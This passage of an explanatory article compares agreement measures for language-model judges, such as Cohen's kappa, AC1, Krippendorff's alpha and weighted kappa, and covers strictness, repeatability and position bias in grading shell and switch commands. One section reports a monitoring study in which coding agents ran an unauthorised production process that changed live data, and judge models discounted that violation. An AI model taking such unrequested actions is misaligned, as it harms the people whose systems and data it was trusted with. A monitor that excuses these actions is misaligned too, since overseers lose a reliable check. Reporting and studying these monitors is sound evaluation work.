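*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, reports diagnoses of personality disorders by pairs of raters. One pair saw ten patients and agreed that nine did not have dependent personality disorder. Only one rater diagnosed it in the tenth. Agreement was 90%, κ was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Although it seems odd that one disagreement should remove all credit for agreeing on the other nine patients, one rater never made the diagnosis, so these ten patients provide no evidence that the two would ever recognise the same case.

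*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) goes further and suggests that it might always be appropriate to use AC1. Three evaluators had classified 57 clinical trials by whether each one randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, κ was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881. However, the published counts make κ look like the better description, because the evaluators agreed that most trials randomised individuals but hardly agreed at all on which ones did not. One evaluator put four trials in the community category, another put six there, and the third put none. The 84% agreement implies that only one trial got that label from two evaluators.

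Vach and Gerke (2023) argue against AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that γ is the rate at which two random raters with the same pass rate would disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a result, AC1 rises as verdicts become more lopsided, while κ falls. In one of their examples, two raters each rate 90% of items positive and never rate the same item negative. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest figure possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while κ is −0.11.

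The same problem affects the common tool. Two judges that each passed 94 out of 100 commands at random, without reading them, would have an expected AC1 of about 0.87, only 0.04 below the real judges' 0.91.

Researchers who use language models as judges have not settled on one measure of agreement. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 because κ falls towards zero when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ for the same reason and reports AC1, percent agreement and PABAK, a rescaled percent agreement that equals 2pₒ − 1 for pass-or-fail verdicts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports percent agreement, κ and AC1. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to all such coefficients when the right verdicts are known, since judges can then be scored against those verdicts with no need to correct for chance.

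For grading commands, Vach and Gerke seem to have the stronger argument. Judges are used mainly to catch bad commands, and AC1 can be high even when two judges never catch the same one. κ falls in that case, but it also falls when bad commands are merely rare, so it helps to look at the rejections directly.

### Agreement about rejections

*Specific agreement* is percent agreement for one kind of verdict. For rejections, it measures how often a second judge also rejects a command, given that the first has rejected it. With two judges, averaged over which one goes first, the formula is:

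specific agreement on rejections = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Agreement on failures is 4/12, or 33%, for the common tool and 76/92, or 83%, for the obscure tool. The matching formula for passes, 2a / (2a + b + c), gives 96% for the common tool and 85% for the obscure tool.

These figures are easier to act on than κ. On the common tool, each judge rejects six outputs, but only two of those are rejected by both. Almost all of the 92% agreement is on passes. With a larger panel, the same calculation can be applied to the average over all pairs of judges.

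Specific agreement still depends on prevalence. The two judges that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of rejections when half of the commands are good, but on only 50% when 95% are good. Both judges still catch most bad commands in the second case, but bad commands are so rare that false alarms make up half of each judge's rejections. Specific agreement also doesn't show which judge is right when they disagree. A command that only one judge rejects may be a false alarm or a fault that the other judge missed.

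### Panels, grades and scores

Cohen's κ covers two judges and unordered categories. Other data need other measures.

| Measure | Data it suits | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any verdicts | Two or more |
| Cohen's κ | Unordered categories | Two |
| Weighted κ | Ordered grades | Two |
| Fleiss' κ | Unordered categories, same number of verdicts on every item | Two or more |
| Krippendorff's α | Any scale, with or without missing verdicts | Two or more |
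| AC1 | Unordered categories (a version called AC2 handles ordered ones) | Two or more |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more |

When several judges grade the same item as a *panel*, percent agreement can be calculated in more than one way. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of models that use software tools, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini sort 607 responses into four classes. All three judges gave the same label to 553 responses, two agreed on 53, and all three differed on one. Unanimous agreement is therefore 91.1%, and a majority agreed on 99.8% of responses. Pairwise agreement is the share of judge pairs that gave the same label. All three pairs agree on a unanimous response and one of the three agrees on a two-to-one split, so pairwise agreement is (553 + 53/3) / 607, or 94.0%.

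*Fleiss' κ* is calculated from the pairwise figure as (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P̄ is the average share of agreeing pairs and Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all verdicts. For Lumen-bench, κ is 0.781. A panel can also mix people and models. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a paper on software that writes literature surveys, Fleiss' κ was 0.658 for a panel of human experts and 0.640 after a language model replaced one of them.

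Cohen's κ and Fleiss' κ differ in how they handle *strictness*, meaning how readily a judge rejects outputs compared with other judges. Cohen's κ calculates chance agreement from each judge's own pass rate, while Fleiss' κ and Scott's π, an older measure for two judges, pool the judges' verdicts. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues prefer Scott's π in *Judging the Judges* (2024) because a difference in pass rates is part of the disagreement we want to measure, and Cohen's κ adjusts for some of it. Suppose one judge passes 80 of 100 commands, and a stricter judge passes 40 of those 80 and none of the other 20. They agree on 60% of the commands, which gives a Cohen's κ of 0.29 and a Scott's π of 0.17.

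Unequal strictness also limits how high κ can be. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three judges looked for contradictions between pairs of statements in privacy policies. On one dataset, Google's model found a contradiction in 6.5% of pairs and OpenAI's in 16.4%. Even if OpenAI's model had flagged every pair that Google's did, κ between them could not have exceeded 0.52, and the actual value was 0.42. The paper attributes its modest κ values to the rarity of contradictions, but for these two judges, much of the shortfall from a perfect κ of 1 must come from the difference in strictness.

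*Krippendorff's α* works from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn from the whole pool, whichever items they belong to. A disagreement between pass and fail counts as 1, while a disagreement between numerical scores counts as the squared difference, so 7 against 8 counts as 1 and 7 against 9 as 4. α can still be calculated when some verdicts are missing, because it uses whatever pairs exist. If one of three judges returns an unreadable grade, the other two verdicts on that command still count. With two judges and no missing verdicts, α nearly equals Scott's π.

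Judges that give a command three and two marks out of four are closer than judges that give it four and zero, but ordinary κ counts both cases simply as disagreement. *Weighted κ* allows for near misses by giving each pair of grades a penalty equal to the distance between them (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights). It is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. The choice of weights can change the result. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court rulings, two annotators had a weighted κ of 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights on the same counts. The prevalence effect also applies to weighted κ when one grade dominates.

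For numerical scores, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the commands. The usual version for a single judge, ICC(2,1), divides the variance between commands by the sum of that variance, the variance between judges' average scores, and the residual variance. ICC(2,k) applies to the average score of k judges and is higher because averaging partly cancels out individual judges' quirks.

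### Why correlation is not agreement

Researchers often report an ordinary correlation between judges' scores, but it doesn't measure agreement. Suppose one judge scores five commands 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and a stricter judge scores the same commands 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 1, because adding or subtracting a constant leaves it unchanged. Yet the judges never give the same command the same score, and if the pass mark is 7, they disagree on whether two of the five commands pass. The intraclass correlation, which counts the two-point difference as disagreement, is 0.56, and α for numerical scores is 0.40.

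*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several measures for this reason. Correlations measure how similarly the judge and human markers rank the answers, and the mean absolute error measures how far apart their marks are. κ at the pass mark measures their agreement on whether an answer passes, which is the decision that matters most to a student.

Comparing the measures can also show how judges disagree. If judges differ only by a constant amount, rank correlation will be high and α low. In *MÖVE*, three judges scored whether answers were faithful to a source text. Mistral Large 3's scores averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o mini's 0.823, which suggests a difference in strictness. But α was 0.51 and the average rank correlation was only 0.55, so the judges also ordered the answers differently, and subtracting 0.075 from Mistral Large 3's scores would have removed little of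 the disagreement.

Judges can also agree on averages while disagreeing on individual items. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), DeepSeek and GPT-4o compared outputs from a model before and after researchers adjusted its values. The two judges gave the main method almost the same overall score, +15.25% and +15.42%, but agreed on only 59.2% of 7,200 individual comparisons (κ = 0.393). Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern with trivia questions. A program that checked whether the reply contained the reference answer ranked nine models almost exactly as humans did (rank correlation 0.99), but its Scott's π with humans was only 0.64. Judges like these may be good enough for ranking the models that write commands, but judging whether a particular command is safe to run requires agreement on individual items.

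### Six judges of safety

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) show how far raw and chance-corrected agreement can diverge for one set of judges. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged answers written by GPT-4o mini. Of the English answers, 300 responded to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and another 56 to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. The judges had no reference answers and gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria, four of which appear here.

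| Criterion | Advice: agreement | Advice: α | Violence: agreement | Violence: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer helpful? | 90.14% | 0.19 | 90.19% | 0.78 |
| Is the answer safe? | 73.77% | −0.04 | 91.95% | 0.60 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.77% | 0.40 | 95.47% | 0.90 |
| Does it explain itself? | 77.07% | 0.54 | 77.23% | 0.52 |

Percent agreement on helpfulness is almost the same for advice requests and violent requests, but α is 0.19 for the advice requests and 0.78 for the violent ones. The judges called nearly all of the advice helpful, so they had little chance to show they could recognise unhelpful answers. The violent requests produced a more even mix of verdicts.

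The negative α for the safety of advice has a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly rated it safe. If five judges passed everything and a sixth rejected everything, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would agree on every answer, giving 67% agreement and an α of −0.20. The real figures are not far from these. Pairs of judges agreed 73.77% of the time despite a basic difference over what "safe" means.

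The α of 0.40 for refusals must be based on very few "refusal" verdicts among the 1,800 that six judges gave on 300 answers. If three judges called one answer a refusal, the other three did not, and the data contained no other refusals, α would be 0.40 and agreement would be 99.8%. One more disputed answer could have changed α a great deal.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw and chance-corrected figures together. Based on the refusal row, it may also help to report the number of verdicts in the rarer category, because without it readers can't tell real disagreement from a shortage of cases.

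### What counts as the same verdict

Calculating agreement requires deciding which verdicts match, and this decision can matter more than the choice of coefficient. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compared pairs of generated job interviews and either picked the one less likely to have been written by an AI or called a tie. GPT-4o called a tie in 32% of all comparisons and Llama 3.3 in 17%.

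In one set of 200 comparisons, the two judges gave identical answers in 61 and picked opposite winners in 27. In the remaining 112, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner. Counting only identical answers as agreement gives a rate of 30.5%. When the researchers also counted the 112 comparisons where only one judge called a tie, the rate rose to 86.5%.

De Baer and colleagues conclude that agreement is high when judges can express uncertainty. This is generous, because their rule counts a tie as agreement with any answer, so a judge that called every comparison a tie would agree perfectly with every other judge. If comparisons in which either judge called a tie were left out instead, agreement would be at most 61 out of 88, or 69%, and lower if some of the 61 identical answers were ties.

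When judges can grade a command as "partly correct", researchers must decide whether to count that answer as matching "correct", as matching "incorrect" or as a separate category. If a study doesn't report its rules for counting matches, readers can't compare its agreement figure with those from other studies.

### How precise the figures are

A sample of 100 commands gives an estimate of how often two judges agree. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The standard large-sample formula gives an interval for κ of about −0.07 to 0.65 for the common tool and about 0.53 to 0.82 for the obscure tool. The first interval is wider because κ for the common tool depends heavily on the number of commands that both judges fail, which is only two. The difference between the two values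 of κ is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the eight-point difference in percent agreement is not.

Most agreement coefficients have formulas for confidence intervals, but these are easy to misuse. Gwet argues in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that researchers have routinely built confidence intervals for Fleiss' κ from a variance formula that is invalid for that purpose.

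A common alternative is the *bootstrap*. A program draws 100 commands at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some commands appear several times and others not at all. It calculates κ for the new sample, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In Lumen-bench, 1,000 resamples gave an interval of 0.726 to 0.833 around the κ of 0.781. The researchers first removed a duplicate response, which would otherwise have counted as extra evidence.

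Tests of commands often contain near-duplicates, because several commands answer the same request. Suppose five models each attempt 20 tasks, producing 100 commands. If the wording of one task is ambiguous, the judges may split on all five of its commands for the same reason. Drawing commands one at a time ignores this and makes the confidence interval too narrow, so the program should draw whole tasks, each with all five commands. If splits within a task have a correlation of 0.5, a standard approximation shows that the 100 commands carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33 independent ones. The interval should then be about 1.7 times as wide as the one from drawing single commands.

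Comparing tools also requires drawing the tasks separately for each tool, so that every resample keeps the original balance of tasks between tools. *Whose Safety?* does this for the groups in its data, drawing 2,000 resamples within each group.

### What "substantial" agreement means

Papers often translate κ into words. On the most popular scale, from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary. The κ of 0.781 from Lumen-bench is "substantial" on their scale, though its confidence interval extends into "almost perfect". Wongpakaran and colleagues list two scales with different cutoffs, on which the same κ would be "good" (Altman) or "excellent"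 (Fleiss).

The thresholds for acceptable reliability are also conventions. Liu, Qiu and colleagues use a κ of 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement and note that many texts set it at 0.80. For α, MÖVE treats 0.67 as acceptable and 0.80 as good. These thresholds don't account for prevalence or the consequences of a judge's errors. The same κ might be adequate for ranking models but far too low for deciding whether to run a command that deletes files.

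The labels are especially misleading when researchers apply them to AC1, because Landis and Koch devised their scale for κ, and AC1 is usually higher on the same data. On that scale, the two judges' agreement about the common tool is "fair" by κ and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke warn against applying the labels to AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

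## Strictness, bias and repeatability of individual judges

Two judges with the same information about `find` can still grade a `find` command differently. One may apply a stricter standard for passing, or may return the opposite verdict when asked again. The wording of the prompt and the order of the answers can also change a verdict, and some judges give higher grades to output that resembles their own. Each of these causes of disagreement needs a different remedy, and a low agreement figure doesn't show which one is responsible.

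### Strictness

In this invented example, two judges always agree on a command's score out of 10, so they rank the commands identically. The lenient judge passes any command that scores 6 or more, while the strict judge requires at least 8. Both grade 100 commands for simple requests and 100 for complicated ones.

| | Simple requests | Complicated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Commands scoring 8 to 10 | 80 | 40 |
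| Commands scoring 6 or 7 | 5 | 30 |
| Commands scoring 0 to 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 70% |
| κ | 0.83 | 0.44 |

The judges disagree only on commands that score 6 or 7. Commands for complicated requests are more likely to be partly right, so agreement on them is 25 points lower, even though neither judge's standards change and neither has less knowledge of those commands. Lowering the strict judge's pass mark to 6 would remove every disagreement.

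A difference in strictness tends to make splits go in one direction. Let b be the number of commands that only the first judge passes, and c the number that only the second passes. The judges' totals then differ by |b − c|, so at least that many splits must occur. The other 2 × min(b, c) splits arise because the judges fail different commands. For the complicated requests, b is 30 and c is 0, so the difference in strictness accounts for all 30 splits. If b were 20 and c were 10, it would account for only 10 of the 30.

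*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured strictness on school essays. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All twelve models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. On English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

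The closest evidence to command grading comes from *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026), by the AI safety group Apollo Research. Sixteen judge models read 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, into which another model had inserted faults such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions. The judges scored the severity of each fault from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores, and Claude models lower ones.

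Apollo Research describes two sessions in detail. In the first, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production process, which changed live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token to a file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public.

| Judge | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
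| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation in the first session but discounted it because the fix was correct and the system was internal. Apollo Research found that Claude models often reason this way, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discount violations the least. If a score of 7 triggered an alert, three of these seven judges would flag the production run, and only GPT-5.5 would flag the token.

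The table also shows that the difference in strictness between two judges isn't always a fixed number of points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the first session and one point below it on the second, so adding a constant to either judge's scores would not reconcile them. The reference scores don't settle which judge was right, because they come from a more elaborate set of language models that were told which fault had been inserted. Apollo Research's staff checked 100 of the reference scores by hand and agreed with 99.

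These judges graded harm, and a judge that is strict about harm may not be strict about whether a command does its task. But judges of commands must similarly decide which flaws to excuse. For example, a command might work only with administrator rights, or print the right answer along with extra lines. A judge can reasonably pass or fail either one unless the rubric covers it.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between judges. Four models tested 18 web applications by operating them in a browser and marked each of 1,401 steps as a pass or a fail. Three people tested the same applications by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with one another on 86% to 88% of steps, and with the people on 85% to 86%. GPT-5.2 agreed with the other models on only 33% to 39%, and with the people on 36%.

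A judge that chose pass or fail by coin toss would agree with any other judge about half the time, so GPT-5.2 was more systematic than that. It may have failed most of the steps that the others passed, but Tran and colleagues give no cause when they discuss the result, so I would not assume that strictness explains it.

Vibe Code Bench normally counts a workflow as failed when the evaluator runs out of time or returns no readable result, so an evaluator that has trouble operating the browser could look strict. GPT-5.2 also cost $0.093 per workflow, against $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would be consistent with its runs ending early. A judge of commands only has to read, and when all the judges read the same sessions in Apollo Research's test, GPT-5.5 was among the best. The Vibe Code Bench result is therefore weak evidence that GPT judges would differ from other judges when grading commands.

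The usual remedy for unequal strictness is to have every judge grade anchors, which are items with known grades, and then adjust that judge's scores or pass mark. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 anchor essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark dropped from 56% to 10%. Calibration did not remove disagreements about particular essays. Similarly, moving a pass mark can't remove the disagreements between two judges when each passes some items that the other fails.

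Researchers also need to regrade anchors when the judge changes. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted strictness, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading just 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. For commands, researchers can use anchors they have already run, and the results give a firmer standard than a human essay score. The anchor set should include partly correct commands, since judges with different pass marks may agree on all the others.

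### Repeatability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one. If a judge has a 60% chance of passing a command and a 40% chance of failing it, two runs will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Two different judges with the same odds would also agree 52% of the time, even though neither is stricter than the other on that command.

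In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. The 29 tasks ranged from writing to code, and both answers in each pair were good, which made the choice hard. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. Most tasks were much steadier, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. One task reached 56%, which is possible because a judge could also call a tie. The order of the answers varied between trials, so some flips may be due to order rather than chance.

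Random variation between trials doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the two judges. Taking the majority verdict over 50 trials should have made each judge's results fairly steady, but the two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks, or 76% (κ = 0.51). In three cases, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. This resembles a difference in strictness, where one judge has a higher threshold for the gap in quality that separates a win from a tie.

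Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token. In Yagubyan's test, this cut flips from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined a safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute that left the temperature unset, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Some borderline items flipped between pass and fail in up to about half of 20 identical runs. Even with random sampling turned off, one or two of the seven borderline items still flipped. Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting.

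A judge's verdict can still flip between runs at temperature zero because of how providers run their models. A server processes many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the judge picks, and the rest of its reasoning follows from that token. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gives this as a likely cause, along with differences in hardware, but did not test it.

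Ayyagari measured how often verdicts still flip when each judge is fixed to one version at temperature zero. Four judges compared the same chat answers ten times. The share of pairs of runs with different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least steady judge. These rates are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's. One odd verdict in ten runs counts as 10% by Yagubyan's method but 20% by Ayyagari's, because it disagrees with the other nine and so accounts for 9 of the 45 pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate on one benchmark was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. The flips had little effect on its overall ranking of ten models, and the top five were the same in all ten runs.

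Setting the temperature to zero can also hide how uncertain a verdict is. A judge that would pass a command in 55% of runs at a normal temperature may pass it every time at zero, although the command is just as borderline. Running the judge several times at a normal temperature and taking the majority verdict at least shows when the verdicts are split. In Yagubyan's data, three trials were enough to match the 50-trial majority 90% of the time, and eleven were enough for 95%. On the hardest tasks, reaching 90% took fifteen trials.

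Averaging repeated scores only cancels random variation. Sunkavalli found that it made a judge steadier but not more accurate, and Apollo Research found that it barely improved most judges' scores.

The exact flip rates probably don't apply to commands, since Yagubyan and Ayyagari both had judges compare chat answers, often of similar quality. A command with an obvious error should produce fewer flips. Flips should still be concentrated on close calls, because Tamba found the same pattern with pass-or-fail verdicts. Verdicts are most likely to flip on commands that are partly right or that use flags the judge has only partly learned.

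### Prompt wording and answer order

People who set up two judges may wrongly think that they have asked both the same question. Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten tasks, with 20 trials for each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%).

That figure is rough, because with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording. And when a judge's verdicts on a task split almost evenly, two sets of 20 trials can have different majorities even with identical prompts. In a second test, using Sunkavalli's essays, the ranking of judges by strictness stayed much the same after the rubric was paraphrased in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but less so in English (0.56).

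Sensitivity to wording should also affect the grading of commands, because a short prompt leaves many decisions to the judge. A judge might pass `du -d 0 -h` when asked "Does this command accomplish the task?" but fail it when asked "Is this command correct?" because it doesn't match the reference. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving all judges the same prompt and stating in the rubric how to treat differences in format, extra output and unnecessary flags. Grading a sample again with a second wording then shows how much of the agreement depends on the first.

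When a judge compares two answers, *position bias* is a tendency to favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. It is separate from repeatability, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) shows with four small open models. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of them.

Norman and colleagues found the same combination of high repeatability and position bias in two of their 21 judges. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Gemini 2.5 Pro's position bias was only 0.002, so judges from the same maker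 can differ greatly.

An answer's position seems to matter more when a judge can't tell which answer is right. Swapping the order of the answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench but 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which do well on JudgeBench, changed a smaller share of their verdicts there than on MT-Bench. If this pattern holds for commands, position bias should be worst for the tools a judge knows least about.

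A biased judge can still score well on the usual accuracy measure. Qwen 3 8B matched the human choice on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons, not far below the best judge's 85%, but its κ was only 0.41. Across all 21 judges, the average gap between accuracy and κ was 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement can't account for all of the gap between exact-match scores and κ, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third. Claude Opus 4.6's exact-match score of 84.8% would then correspond to a κ of (0.848 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.77, but its reported κ is 0.49. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the exact-match score leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while κ appears to include them. Working backwards from a κ of 0.49 gives agreement of about 66% with ties included,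 the same figure that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023. About half of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 would then come from ties and half from chance.

Position bias also affects judges of code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), controlling for answer order changed the measured accuracy of general-purpose models by 8 to 24 percentage points and of models trained as judges by 10 to 45 points. Reward models, which score each answer separately, showed no such effect.

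A judge that sees one command and returns a pass or a fail should not show position bias, because there is no second answer to favour. Position bias is therefore less of a concern for most command grading than for chat. It could still arise when a judge picks the better of two commands, or possibly when the prompt shows a reference command beside the candidate. The remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times.

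### Preference for the judge's own or similar output

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. The tendency may extend to models from the same maker, which often write alike. One proposed mechanism is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to any text it reads, and it assigns a high probability to text like its own. If it also rates more probable text higher, it will favour its own style even without recognising who wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that support some version of this, including one that found same-family preference even when judges followed a rubric.

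Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with a separate estimate of their true quality. Running the commands can provide that estimate. Suppose a judge passes 90 of 100 commands from its own model family and 70 of 100 from another. If tests show that 85 and 70 of them work, the judge has passed 5 too many from its own family. If 70 work in each group, it has passed 20 too many, even though its pass rates are the same.

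Two of the studies above contain possible but inconclusive examples of self-preference. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 tasks. However, GPT-4o-mini had written the answers that the study labels as first, and Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above the open model Qwen3-235B on one benchmark. A length limit had cut off some of the answers on that benchmark, which may have affected the ranking.

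A judge can also be too lenient with all code, whoever wrote it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano et al., 2025), eight models judged 2,686 Java and Python functions written by people and by the same eight models. The researchers ran tests to see which functions worked. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, yet it passed half of the functions that were wrong. These models are now old, but the method would suit commands well because the tests don't depend on anyone's taste.

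An older result for GPT-4o shows why poor agreement shouldn't be attributed to self-preference without a comparison. In *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro to explain their choices in simple strategy games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Three people checked each explanation for logical or arithmetic errors, such as treating a payoff of 3 as higher than 5. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged the same explanations.

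| Author of the explanations | GPT-4o's κ with humans | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's κ with humans | Fleiss' κ among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.044 | 0.555 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.159 | 0.301 | 0.31 |

GPT-4o did slightly better on its own explanations than on Gemini's, so favouring itself can't be the main reason for its poor results. Passing nearly everything would also produce a κ near zero, but Mensfelt and colleagues don't report GPT-4o's pass rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human verdicts about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Every judge except GPT-4o agreed less on GPT-4o's explanations, perhaps because the errors in them were harder to spot. These figures come from judges released in 2024 and early 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones.

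Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer is a simple precaution against self-preference. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) includes a test for judges of code that labels one answer as coming from the judge's own model family. The code stays the same, so any change in the verdict must come from the label. A judge can still recognise a familiar style when the name is hidden, but this matters less for short commands because most models would write something like `find /workspace -type f -amin +60` in much the same way. Long scripts and device configurations have more recognisable style, including comments and chosen names, so researchers who grade them have more reason to use a judge from a different maker.

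## Agreement across three vendors' command languages

Network switches from different manufacturers do the same jobs but take different commands, which makes them convenient for testing whether agreement between judges depends on the command language. In *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation*, Jerônimo Menezes and colleagues (2026) had five models write the same settings in three vendors' languages, and the same three judges graded all the results. The judges disagreed most often on Huawei's commands. The study provides the most direct evidence on how agreement changes between command languages, although a technical fault seems to have distorted part of it.

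### From a desired state to commands

Each task starts from a Desired State Model (DSM), a structured description of how a switch should be set up, written without any vendor's commands. Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues, in *dsm2cli*, describe the software behind the benchmark and give an example. The port Ethernet1/1 should be switched on, work in "access" mode, and belong to VLAN 20, which has the name "usuarios" (users). A VLAN is a virtual network that keeps one group of devices separate from others on the same switch. The example commands for a Cisco switch are:

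```
interface Ethernet1/1
switchport
switchport mode access
switchport access vlan 20
no shutdown
```

The first line selects the port. The next three make it an ordinary switch port that serves only VLAN 20, and the last turns it on. The commands don't give the VLAN its name. Both judges in the example pass them, but a stricter judge could call the missing name an omission.

The benchmark has five use cases.

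| Use case | What the switch has to do |
|---|---|
| Access port | Connect a device, such as a computer, to one VLAN |
| Trunk port | Carry several VLANs over one cable by tagging the traffic of each, and put untagged traffic in a chosen VLAN |
| IPv4 interface | Have an IPv4 address on a VLAN, so that it can route traffic in and out |
| IPv6 interface | The same with IPv6, the newer address format |
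| Dual-stack interface | Have both kinds of address on one VLAN |

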